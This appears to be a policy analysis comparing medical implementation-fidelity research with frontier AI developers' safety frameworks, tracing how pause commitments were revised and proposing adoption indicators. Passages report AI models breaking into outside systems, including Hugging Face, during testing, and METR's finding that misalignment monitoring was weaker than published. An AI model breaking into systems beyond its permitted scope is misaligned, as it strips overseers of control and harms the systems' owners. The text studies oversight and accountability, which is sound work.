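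## When does changing a framework improve it, and when does it weaken it?

A revision improves a framework if it helps the framework serve its purpose better in changed conditions, and weakens it if the framework no longer serves that purpose. To judge a revision, people need to know which parts of the framework make it effective. In medicine, researchers have often learned this only after a practice that succeeded in one place had disappointing results in another. Several frontier developers have softened their promises to pause since 2023, and Anthropic's revision is the best documented. The revised text removed the duty to pause in many situations where rivals are close, though Anthropic has since delayed a model.

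### Copying and adapting

*A Conceptual Framework for Implementation Fidelity* (Carroll, Patterson and colleagues, 2007) defines fidelity by content and amount. Content is whether staff deliver the right components. Amount is how often and for how long they deliver them, and to how many of the intended people. The paper treats two other factors as influences on fidelity: quality (how well staff deliver the components) and engagement (how far recipients take part). Researchers can measure all four separately.

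When a company tests an AI model before release, the content is the agreed set of tests, and the amount is the hours spent and the share of models tested. Quality depends largely on how well the testers can bring out the model's full capabilities. Engagement is whether the managers who control the release read the results and take them seriously.

Researchers disagree about how much of a practice its new users may change. Supporters of exact copying argue that a trial shows only that the tested version worked, so any change could make it less effective. The best support for this view comes from *Implementation Matters* (Durlak and DuPre, 2008), which reviewed more than 500 studies of prevention and health programmes, mostly for young people. Programmes that staff carried out well had average effects at least two to three times as large as those with serious delivery problems. But good results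 often came with only about 60% of the programme in place, few studies reported more than 80%, and none recorded perfect delivery by all staff. The review also found some evidence that local changes helped.

*The Dynamic Sustainability Framework* (Chambers, Glasgow and Stange, 2013) argues that a practice can keep improving after its trial ends. Staff, patients and technology all change, so a practice that stays fixed fits its surroundings less and less well. The paper recommends that organisations keep adjusting a practice and measuring whether it still works. Measuring matters as much as adjusting, because without it nobody can tell whether a change is an improvement or a shortcut.

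In *Complex Interventions*, Hawe, Shiell and Riley (2004) suggested a compromise in which the function of each component stays constant but its form can vary. If a programme is supposed to inform patients, for example, one clinic might hand out a leaflet and another might run a class for people who can't read it. Both would be faithful to the programme, but a clinic that gave the leaflet to patients who can't read would not be. This approach requires knowing what each component is for, and the history of the surgical checklist shows that this can be uncertain even for a very simple tool.

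### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The operating team stops to go through some of them aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Team members confirm who the patient is and what the operation is, introduce themselves, discuss likely blood loss and count the instruments.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) followed 3,733 patients before and 3,955 after eight hospitals introduced the checklist, in cities as different as Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania. Deaths fell by almost half, and many health systems then adopted the checklist. From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to publish how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and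 colleagues, 2014) compared about 215,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital introduced a checklist.

| | Before the checklist | After the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals: died in hospital | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Eight hospitals: had a complication | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario: died within 30 days (adjusted) | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Ontario: had a complication (adjusted) | 3.86% | 3.82% |

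Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant, although the hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation.

One explanation is that many Ontario teams ticked the boxes without having the conversations, as Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient safety researcher, argued in an editorial published with the study. Nobody watched the Ontario operations, but Levy, Senter and colleagues (2012) watched 142 operations on children at an American hospital for *Implementing a Surgical Checklist*. The hospital's records showed 100% compliance with the part of the checklist due before the first cut, but no team completed every item, and the average team completed four of 13.

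The eight-hospital study may also have overestimated the benefit. It had no comparison group, and staff knew researchers were watching them. The share of patients who received all six of the basic safety steps that the researchers tracked rose from 34% to only 57% with the checklist, which seems a modest change to have halved the death rate. At the four hospitals in richer countries, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

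Ontario's patients also already had a low risk of dying, so a real benefit would have been hard to detect. This explains only part of the disappointing result, because the study's uncertainty range, from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, excludes a fall of almost half. The range is consistent with a fall of 10% or 15%, which would be well worth having.

A trial in Norway helps choose between these explanations. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, introduced the checklist to surgical departments in a random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, but the overall fall in deaths was not statistically significant. The checklist therefore probably helps when teams use it properly, though less than the first study suggested, and Ontario's usage figures probably included many forms that nobody had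 read aloud.

### Michigan and England

Doctors in intensive care often put a tube into a large vein, and bacteria can enter the blood along it. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) describes a programme in 103 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan. Staff were to wash their hands, cover the patient with sterile drapes, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, avoid the vein in the groin where possible, and remove tubes that patients no longer needed. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 days of tube use to 1.4 within 18 months.

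Besides the checklist, each unit had a doctor and a nurse leading the work, a cart with all the supplies in one place, and regular reports of its own infections. Nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency. Journalists often credited the checklist with the programme's success. *Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011), a later analysis co-written by the programme's leader, credits pressure from other hospitals that had joined, a network in which staff compared notes, and a new belief that these infections were failures that staff could prevent. On this account, the checklist was one of the programme's forms, and its functions were largely served by other parts of the programme.

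England tried to repeat the result in a programme called Matching Michigan, which more than 200 intensive care units joined in stages from 2009. Bion, Richardson and colleagues (2013) report in *Matching Michigan* that the rate in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48. But units still waiting to join were also improving, and the decline did not speed up after staff were trained. Bion and colleagues concluded that the fall was probably part of a wider trend in English hospitals. The original Michigan programme had no comparison group, so a similar trend could account for some of its improvement.

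*Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) adds observations and interviews from the English units. A government agency ran the programme, and many staff saw it as an order from above to do things they were already doing. The English version kept the technical steps more or less intact but lost much of the peer pressure and sense of ownership. If those were the core functions, England changed the programme a good deal while appearing to copy it.

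### Recording what changed

Disputes like these are easier to settle if someone recorded each change when it was made. *The FRAME* (Wiltsey Stirman, Baumann and Miller, 2019) provides a system for doing this. Its users record when a change happened, whether it was planned, who decided on it, what they changed, and whom it affects. They also record the type of change (such as adding, removing or loosening a component), whether it preserves the core functions, and the reasons for it. The reasons include both the goal of the change and the circumstances that led to it, since a change with an official goal such as "better fit" may also have followed a budget cut.

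FRAME was designed for evidence-based treatments and programmes. Nobody has shown that any part of a frontier safety framework reduces harm, so FRAME's users must infer a framework's core functions from the company's stated purpose for it. FRAME still suits these documents well, because companies revise them often and outsiders argue about what each revision did.

### How companies changed their promises to pause

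The most obvious function in a frontier safety framework belongs to the promise to pause, which is meant to stop a dangerous model when the company would rather carry on. According to Axios, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute said that four companies had weakened or dropped such promises, and accused them of "moving the goalposts".

| Company | Earlier promise | Later position |
|---|---|---|
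| Anthropic | 2023: pause training if safety measures fall behind | February 2026: delay only in certain situations, which depend on competitors |
| OpenAI | 2023: stop developing a model whose risk stays "critical" after safeguards | April 2025: halt at "critical" until safeguards are specified, but safeguards may be lowered if a rival releases a high-risk model without them |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: put development or deployment on hold, or add further protective steps | February 2025: the response "may involve" a hold |
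| Meta | February 2025: stop developing a model that reaches "critical" risk | Weakened or dropped by summer 2026, according to the reviewers |

Under the 2025 edition of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI can lower its safeguards only after it confirms that the risks in the world have changed, announces the adjustment publicly, and judges that the adjustment won't meaningfully add to the danger of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in its *Frontier Safety Framework* that some protections do society little good unless every leading developer adopts them, so its own adoption might depend on what others did. Both companies were making the argument about competition described earlier.

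Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, makes that argument in the most detail. If one developer stopped while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separated the commitments it will keep regardless of what others do, such as maintaining its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, from recommendations for the whole industry that it can't promise to follow alone.

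Anthropic (2026) gave two further reasons when it announced the policy. First, its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which ruled out a strong argument that they were safe but did not prove them dangerous. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared. Second, the American government had shown little interest in regulating safety. Anthropic said it could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

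### The argument over Anthropic's revision

People disagree about how strong the original promise was. Anthropic's first policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy also had an exception that originally covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

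Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, but that people could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". One critic, replying on the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had given that impression on more than a dozen occasions. Another said people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, and that he would have expected a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders nevertheless regard the revision as a broken commitment.

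The sharpest criticism on LessWrong was that if a company can rewrite a promise whenever it likes, whether it pauses really depends on whether its leaders think pausing is a good idea. This is true of any voluntary framework, and restoring the old wording would not fix it. A company could partly fix it by announcing each weakening months before it takes effect, or by requiring the consent of someone outside the company.

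Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favorably. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they think an honest account of its limits is better than a promise it wouldn't keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because that could trigger very costly safeguards. In place of the promise to pause, outsiders get a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models that only Anthropic's staff use, and a public list of safety goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. But Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work, and that other companies may copy the weaker promise without the extra openness.

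### Why change logs matter

When Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had weakened between versions, they could not always tell whether the company had learned something or had lowered its standards. They concluded that outsiders can't easily tell the difference without a log of changes and the reasons for them. They also recommend that companies state how much risk they will accept, partly because outsiders can then see any later retreat from that limit.

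Anthropic logs the changes to its framework, and some of the reasons it records are good. In 2024 it extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had pushed staff to run frequent tests at the expense of better ones. In May 2025, the month it put its third level of security into effect, it stopped requiring that level to withstand sophisticated insiders. The timing looks convenient, but Anthropic gave an argument that outsiders can check. It said the main biological threat came from many people getting around a model's safeguards, and theft by a few employees would add little to that threat.

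The entry for version 3.0, by far the largest change, is much less useful. It only calls the update a comprehensive rewrite and links to the announcement, where Anthropic explains its reasons at length but never uses the word "pause". Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for its smaller 2026 revisions but lists none for this one. A company can therefore keep a change log and still leave readers to discover the most important change for themselves. The log should have an entry for each changed commitment, showing the old wording, the new wording and the reason side by side.

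Anthropic does something close to this for its safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original text and target date of goals that the company has finished or substantially changed, so anyone can compare the result with the original promise. One goal was to build an internal method for getting around Anthropic's own safeguards that matched everything that outside participants in its reward programme could find. The goal was due by 1 January 2027, and Anthropic recorded it as complete on 6 October 2026.

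Here is a FRAME-style record of the change to the pause commitment.

| Question | Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|
| When? | 24 February 2026, before models reached the higher safety levels |
| Planned? | Yes |
| Who decided? | Under the policy's own rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
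| What changed? | An implied duty to pause whenever safeguards are inadequate became a duty to delay in certain situations |
| Whom does it affect? | Everyone who decides whether Anthropic trains or releases a frontier model, and the public exposed to the risk |
| What type of change? | Removing and loosening a commitment; adding Risk Reports and a roadmap |
| Did it preserve the core function? | Only in some situations |
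| What was the goal? | Commitments that Anthropic could keep on its own |
| What circumstances led to it? | Competition, unclear test results and little prospect of federal regulation |

Most of these answers come straight from Anthropic's documents. The answer about the core function is a judgment, and it needs a test.

### Did the promise survive?

One can test whether a change preserves a core function by taking a situation in which the old version would have required the company to act and applying the new version to the same facts. The function is preserved if the company must still act, or must do something else that reduces the risk as much. If the company may now carry on without doing either, the change has removed the function in that situation, however good the reasons for it.

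The table applies this test to Anthropic. In each case, the company's safeguards are not good enough, and it has a model that could do or greatly speed up the work of a top research team. The cases include only such models because the new commitments to delay cover no others.

| Situation | Old policy (version 2.2) | Version 3.0 | Function survived? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause | Delay until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead | Mostly |
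| Every close rival has strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until its own are as good | Yes |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Pause, or use the exception and lower its safeguards | May continue | Weakened |
| Nobody knows how good the rivals' safeguards are | Pause, since the exception would not clearly apply | May continue | No |

The case of unknown safeguards may be the most common, because Anthropic says it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Ignorance about rivals was a reason for caution under the old policy, but Anthropic now needs strong evidence about them before it has to delay. Even a clear lead provides only limited safety, because the duty to delay ends when the lead does, whether or not the model has become safer.

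The new Risk Reports don't pass the test as a substitute. They could inform legislators and embarrass the company, but they don't stop Anthropic from releasing a model the same day it reports a serious risk. The old policy also served as what Anthropic calls a "forcing function". Staff built better filters for dangerous biological requests because a launch depended on them. Missing a roadmap goal has no consequence as immediate as a delayed launch. The goal that Anthropic met three months early suggests that public targets can still motivate people, but a single success, on a task for which the company already had a technical plan, is weak evidence.

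Anthropic has since put some of the language back. In April 2026 it clarified that it may consider pausing in other cases, and in the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* it states that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Neither statement changes any answer in the table, because considering a pause doesn't commit Anthropic to one.

### Pauses without a promise

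Both Anthropic and OpenAI have nonetheless slowed down in the months since. In August 2026, OpenAI found that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for hacking ability, and another unreleased model broke into Hugging Face during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. It also began monitoring its most capable models far more closely, which took roughly 20% extra computing. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold and said the model needed stronger safeguards.

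The threshold worked as intended, because a test result changed what OpenAI did. But OpenAI announced at the same time that it was rewriting the framework, saying that most of it dated from 2023 and no longer suited its newest systems. That may well be true, but a company that rewrites its rules while a valuable model waits for approval has a strong interest in rules the model will pass. An obvious check is to ask whether Astra, with its new safeguards, would also have been fit for release under the rules in force before anyone tested it.

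On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay proactive, not a response to an incident, and that it could last longer if progress was unsatisfactory by January. Anthropic had also recently held back some releases because its filters against misuse weren't good enough, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

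These delays count against the view that competition makes any pause impossible. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though a morning's trading is weak evidence of what a pause costs. The delays also closely fit the LessWrong critic's description. Anthropic paused because its leaders thought it was a good idea, and it will resume when they think it is time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, still calls a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

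A doctor who washes her hands voluntarily protects her patients as well as one who follows a rule. But doctors in a hurry may skip it, so the Michigan programme gave nurses the power to stop them. Anthropic could face similar pressure if it reaches January with its safeguards unfinished and a rival about to launch, and its policy doesn't oblige it to wait.

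## How can adoption be measured rather than endorsement?

Measuring adoption requires listing each time a promise applied and checking how often the company kept it. Endorsements are much easier to count because companies publish them. Health researchers have standard measures that separate adoption from endorsement, and long experience of how such measures can mislead. In frontier AI, measuring adoption is also difficult because companies keep much of the best evidence confidential.

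### One pledge, four adoption rates

In this invented example, 20 companies sign a pledge to publish a safety framework and to test every new model for dangerous capabilities before release. A year later, all 20 have released at least one model. Each group in the table includes the groups below it.

| What counts as adoption | Companies | Share of the 20 signatories | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
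| Published a framework | 16 | 80% | – |
| Ran the promised tests on their latest model | 12 | 60% | 75% |
| Finished those tests before release | 9 | 45% | 75% |
| Left evidence that an outsider can check | 5 | 25% | 56% |

The companies promised to test before release, and 45% of them did so for their latest model, so 45% is the adoption rate that matches the pledge. With other measures, the pledge's organisers could accurately announce 80% adoption and a critic could accurately announce 25%.

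An outsider could establish only that at least 25% of the companies kept the promise, not that 45% did, because four companies tested on time but left no evidence. From outside, those four look the same as the 11 that tested late or never, much like the New York City employers that posted no audit.

The adoption rate also depends on the denominator. If five other developers never signed, the companies with checkable evidence are 20% of the industry instead of 25%. If those companies serve 70% of users, someone could also truthfully report that most users have a model with verified tests. The table covers only each company's latest model, so a company that tested that model but skipped the previous three counts as fully compliant.

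### Two standard sets of measures

Enola Proctor and colleagues proposed eight "implementation outcomes" in 2011 to separate whether people use a practice from whether it works. *Ten years of implementation outcomes research* (Proctor, Bunger and colleagues, 2023) restates the definitions and reviews 400 studies that measured at least one of the outcomes. It gives a formula only for penetration. The other fractions below are one way to apply the definitions to a promise to test AI models before release.

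| Outcome | What it measures | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | Whether people find the practice agreeable | Staff who find the tests acceptable | Staff asked |
| Appropriateness | Whether it seems to fit the setting or problem | Staff who think the tests suit the company's models | Staff asked |
| Feasibility | Whether people can carry it out in that setting | Tests that staff could complete with the time and access they had | Tests they attempted |
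| Adoption | Whether an organisation has taken it up | Companies that have run the tests at least once | Companies that signed |
| Fidelity | Whether people do it as designed | Steps carried out as designed | Steps in the test protocol |
| Penetration | How widely people use it within the setting | Models tested | Models the promise covers |
| Implementation cost | What the effort costs | Spending on the tests | Models tested |
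| Sustainability | Whether use continues | Companies still testing after a year | Companies that started |

When applied to models, penetration is calculated the same way as adherence. Proctor's definition of adoption covers an intention or initial decision as well as an action, so a company that has signed a pledge but tested nothing could qualify. The table therefore requires at least one test.

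Acceptability, appropriateness and feasibility are usually matters of opinion, while adoption, fidelity and penetration describe behavior. Health researchers have often chosen to measure opinion. Just over half of the 400 studies measured acceptability, but only 16% measured penetration and about the same share measured sustainability. The three opinion measures are also hard to tell apart. *mHealth Intervention to Promote Nonexercise Physical Activity*, a study of a phone-based programme for people with diabetes, notes that researchers have used "acceptability", "appropriateness" and "feasibility" interchangeably.

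RE-AIM (reach, effectiveness, adoption, implementation and maintenance) is a shorter set of measures for judging whether a programme could do much good outside a small, controlled trial. *Implementing a case management intervention for frequent users of the emergency department* defines reach as a proportion of patients and adoption as a proportion of workplaces. The table extends that approach to all five measures.

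| Measure | In a health programme | For a promise to test AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Patients who receive the programme ÷ patients it is meant for | People using tested models ÷ people using any model the promise covers |
| Effectiveness | Infections ÷ patients, compared with the rate without the programme | Serious incidents ÷ models in use, compared with the rate without testing |
| Adoption | Clinics that take part ÷ clinics invited | Companies that test ÷ companies asked to test |
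| Implementation | Components delivered as designed ÷ components planned | Test steps done as designed ÷ steps in the protocol |
| Maintenance | Clinics still running the programme later ÷ clinics that started | Companies still testing a year later ÷ companies that started |

RE-AIM's users also ask whether the adopters are typical. *Evaluation of a workplace intervention to promote commuter cycling* defines adoption as the percentage and representativeness of the workplaces willing to take part. This matters for AI because the companies that agree to testing may be the ones that were already careful. If so, adoption by 12 of 20 companies (60%) would reduce risk less than if those 12 were typical.

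Even when a measure is a fraction, its numerator can include people who have done very little. *Evaluating Active U*, an assessment of an online exercise programme, counted people towards reach once they had logged in, filled in a short survey and registered. That is a sensible definition of reach, but somebody could register and never exercise, in roughly the same way that a company could sign a pledge and never act on it.

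### How measurement misleads in health

Researchers also have to agree on how to calculate adherence before they can compare results. *Measuring guideline adherence in physiotherapy* cites a 2012 review of 43 reports that found adherence rates from 1% to 100% and no standard way of measuring them. A decade later there were 46 more reports, and many researchers were still inventing their own methods.

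Self-reports are the cheapest evidence to collect, but they tend to be too high. Widyahening and colleagues attribute this to people misremembering and preferring answers that make them look good. The error can be large. People with diabetic foot ulcers often have to wear a device that takes pressure off the foot. In *The Validity and Reliability of Self-Reported Adherence to Using Offloading Treatment*, patients' estimates of how much they wore it exceeded the measured figure by 43 percentage points on average. Subtracting 43 points from each answer would not correct this, because the gap for most patients could be anything from about 4 to 90 points.

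The evidence on doctors is more mixed. *Quality of care of Egyptian asthmatic children* reports that doctors can understate as well as overstate what they do, compared with patients' charts. *Attitudes of Palestinian Health-Care Professionals in Gaza to Clinical Practice Guideline* cites evidence that self-reports agree quite well with records, as the Dutch GPs' figures apparently did. However, *Effects of a computerised guideline support tool on child healthcare professionals' response* points out that staff who keep poor notes will appear in records to follow a guideline less often than they do. That study used both a questionnaire and records to check each against the other.

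Better survey questions help measure adoption. Widyahening and colleagues asked doctors about specific actions in a set period, worded the questions neutrally and promised confidentiality. A survey of AI companies could likewise ask a tester, "Did your team finish the biological tests before the last release?" Asking whether the company follows its framework would probably get a much vaguer answer.

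Watching people avoids relying on their memory but can change what they do. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* cites a study by Srigley and colleagues in which hand hygiene compliance was three times as high under direct observation as under an electronic monitoring system. In other comparisons it summarises, open observers recorded compliance 7 to 16 points higher than secret observers in studies before 2009, and 30 to 34 points higher in studies after a stricter international standard appeared that year.

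*Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* describes a trial of electronic counters in two rooms of an intensive care unit in São Paulo. In the first phase, human observers recorded 56.3% compliance and the counters recorded 51.0%. In the second, the observers recorded 64.7% and the counters 70.6%. When the counters ran day and night with no observer present, compliance was 40.3%. The observers had counted fairly accurately, but staff complied more often when they were being observed. Some of the gap may have another cause, since the 40.3% figure includes nights and comes from a different period.

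This effect should be strongest where compliance is easy. *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting* lists ease of compliance as one of three influences on it, along with low normal compliance and many chances to comply. A few days before an expected audit, an AI company can fill in missing log entries, but it can't run a three-month laboratory trial. Announced audits are therefore better evidence about lengthy tests than about paperwork. Hospitals' own reports can also mislead, as Ontario's near-perfect figures for checklist use probably did.

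Countries also grade themselves under the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement on preventing the spread of disease. All 196 parties must assess their own readiness every year, and they can also invite outside experts to assess it, ideally every four or five years, as Razavi, Collins and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evaluating implementation of International Health Regulations core capacities*. *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* compares 1,445 pairs of self-assessed and external scores from 93 countries that had both assessments in the same year, between 2016 and 2023.

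Countries gave themselves higher scores overall than the outside experts did. But in the 2022–2023 editions, the average difference was no longer statistically significant for 25 of the 28 indicators. Countries may have become more realistic, or the newer questionnaires may have been clearer. The comparison also leaves out countries that never invited the experts, and those countries may overrate themselves more. The two kinds of score were related even before those editions, with correlations between matched items ranging from 0.51 to 0.79 in *An ecological study on the association between International Health Regulations*.

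Self-assessment is a fairly promising way to measure adoption in AI. It is easy enough to do every year, and it is more believable if outsiders sometimes answer the same questions from their own evidence. The outsiders need to choose some of the companies they check, though, or the least reliable self-assessments may never be checked.

### Indicators for an AI framework

The five indicators below track a commitment from the test result to the decision and into the following year. Measuring each one requires internal records, because a company can produce the public version without changing much.

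| Indicator | Fraction | Source of evidence | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers met | Test results that crossed a threshold ÷ all results compared with a threshold | Dated raw results for every model, including those only staff use | Test weakly, or raise the threshold |
| Actions taken on time | Required actions completed by their deadline ÷ actions required | Time stamps in release and access systems | Delay declaring that the trigger was met, so that the clock starts late |
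| Decisions changed | Releases delayed, altered or cancelled ÷ planned releases with a result over the threshold | The launch plan from before the test, beside the final decision | Write an ambitious plan in order to retreat from it |
| Exceptions granted | Exceptions ÷ occasions on which the rule applied | The exceptions log, checked against actual system settings | Narrow the rule so that no exception is needed |
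| Use a year later | Commitments still followed in their original form ÷ commitments followed at the start | The same records, judged by the old wording and the new | Keep the name and weaken the content |

Suppose a company tests six models against four thresholds each, and three of the 24 results cross a threshold, each for a different model. The company adds the required safeguards on time for two of these models and changes its launch plan for one. Its on-time rate is 67%, and its rate of changed decisions is 33%. Readers could not learn from a statement that the company tested all six models that it left its launch plans unchanged for two of the three that crossed a threshold.

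A low rate of triggers may mean that the models are safe or that the tests are poor, so the record should include the hours spent and the methods used to bring out each model's abilities. Incident counts have the same weakness. In July 2026, after a search of about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff, while assembling material for outside evaluators, found a batch of transcripts that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident. A much wider scan of about 481 million transcripts then found no others as serious. The count of four is far more informative when reported with the number of transcripts scanned, although it still depends on how well the scan worked.

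Exceptions are hard to interpret because some are justified. A doctor may have good reason to depart from a guideline, so the study of the child abuse guideline corrected its adherence scores for intentional departures. An AI company should record the reason for each exception and have a reviewer judge whether the exceptions in a sample were justified.

A log of approved exceptions won't show a safeguard that is off without approval. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for 11 months and that Anthropic disclosed this in August 2026. An auditor who read only the filter policy, or a list of formal exceptions, could easily have missed it. Comparing the policy with the settings on each stream of traffic would have been a better check.

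For the last indicator, the evaluator has to keep the earlier version of the text. The table of contents of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes updated thresholds for two dangers, automated AI research and new biological or chemical weapons. Such updates may be improvements, but a company that meets the new threshold hasn't necessarily kept its earlier commitment. Reporting results under both versions for a year would help distinguish changes in conduct from changes in wording.

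### What public documents cannot show

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has had unusual access to the evidence behind Anthropic's public reports. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published that October, examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developers did not intend. METR worked from the internal version of the August report.

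Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

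Even a careful reader of the public report would therefore have overrated the monitoring. Most existing company scores are also based on what companies publish, so they could be wrong in the same way. This is a single case, and other withheld passages might make a company look better if published. But companies choose what to withhold, so outsiders shouldn't assume that the errors cancel out.

The reviewers described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal report, so they checked Anthropic's account of its monitoring but not the monitoring itself. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say none of their conclusions changed during the process.

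METR had much more access to the records for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic described a large speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just below 2, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

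"Not yet by a factor of 2" is literally true of 1.97, but a reader could equally have assumed 1.3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. METR published that judgment on 5 November, nearly four months after the date the report covers.

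Even with the internal data, METR could not determine how fast research was progressing. According to Brinsa, its main analysis of benchmark scores showed models improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, but other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. In staff polls, employees said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence, and it measures individual speed rather than the overall pace of research. A company that sets a threshold at twice the normal pace therefore needs to state in advance which data and calculation will decide whether it has been crossed, because otherwise whether it counts under "triggers met" depends on who does the calculation.

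### Confidentiality

Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold evidence, such as keeping their research methods from rivals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which could be a safety concern as well as a commercial one. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

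METR's solution is to tell readers whether the redactions mattered. It lists the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where they are relying on its judgment. METR stated that its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, left out nothing important to its conclusions except where the text noted otherwise. Readers have much more reason to trust the published evidence in that case than when METR lists important evidence it couldn't discuss.

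A company can also report its performance as a fraction without disclosing secrets. "The company took seven of eight required actions on time" gives a rival almost nothing to copy. A reviewer with access to the records could confirm the count and publish it while the company kept the test results private. This works less well when a company has only one relevant model, because competitors may learn a good deal from "one trigger met" before an expected launch.

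The arrangement depends on the reviewer. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff desks, company computers and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to Akinai (2026) in the Japanese news outlet *Nihon Jiji Shimbun*. Its chief executive had said in September that such embedded evaluators would verify that companies keep to their safety practices and commitments.

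Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw.

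METR's lack of authority matters less if its job is to measure, because it can report a missed deadline without having the power to stop a release. But METR can lose its access, which gives it a reason to be lenient. Its published record so far is somewhat reassuring. METR contradicted Anthropic's account of its monitoring, and in its review of an earlier risk report in May 2026 it found the argument about automated research inadequately supported, then published an updated review in anticipation of changes to the text. Requiring companies to publicly explain any withdrawal of access would help, as would a second evaluator chosen by somebody else.

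### Measuring a handful of companies

With so few frontier developers, naming each company and listing what it did is more useful than reporting percentages, which don't show which company failed. Researchers also don't need to sample, since METR's pilot covered four of the most important developers at once.

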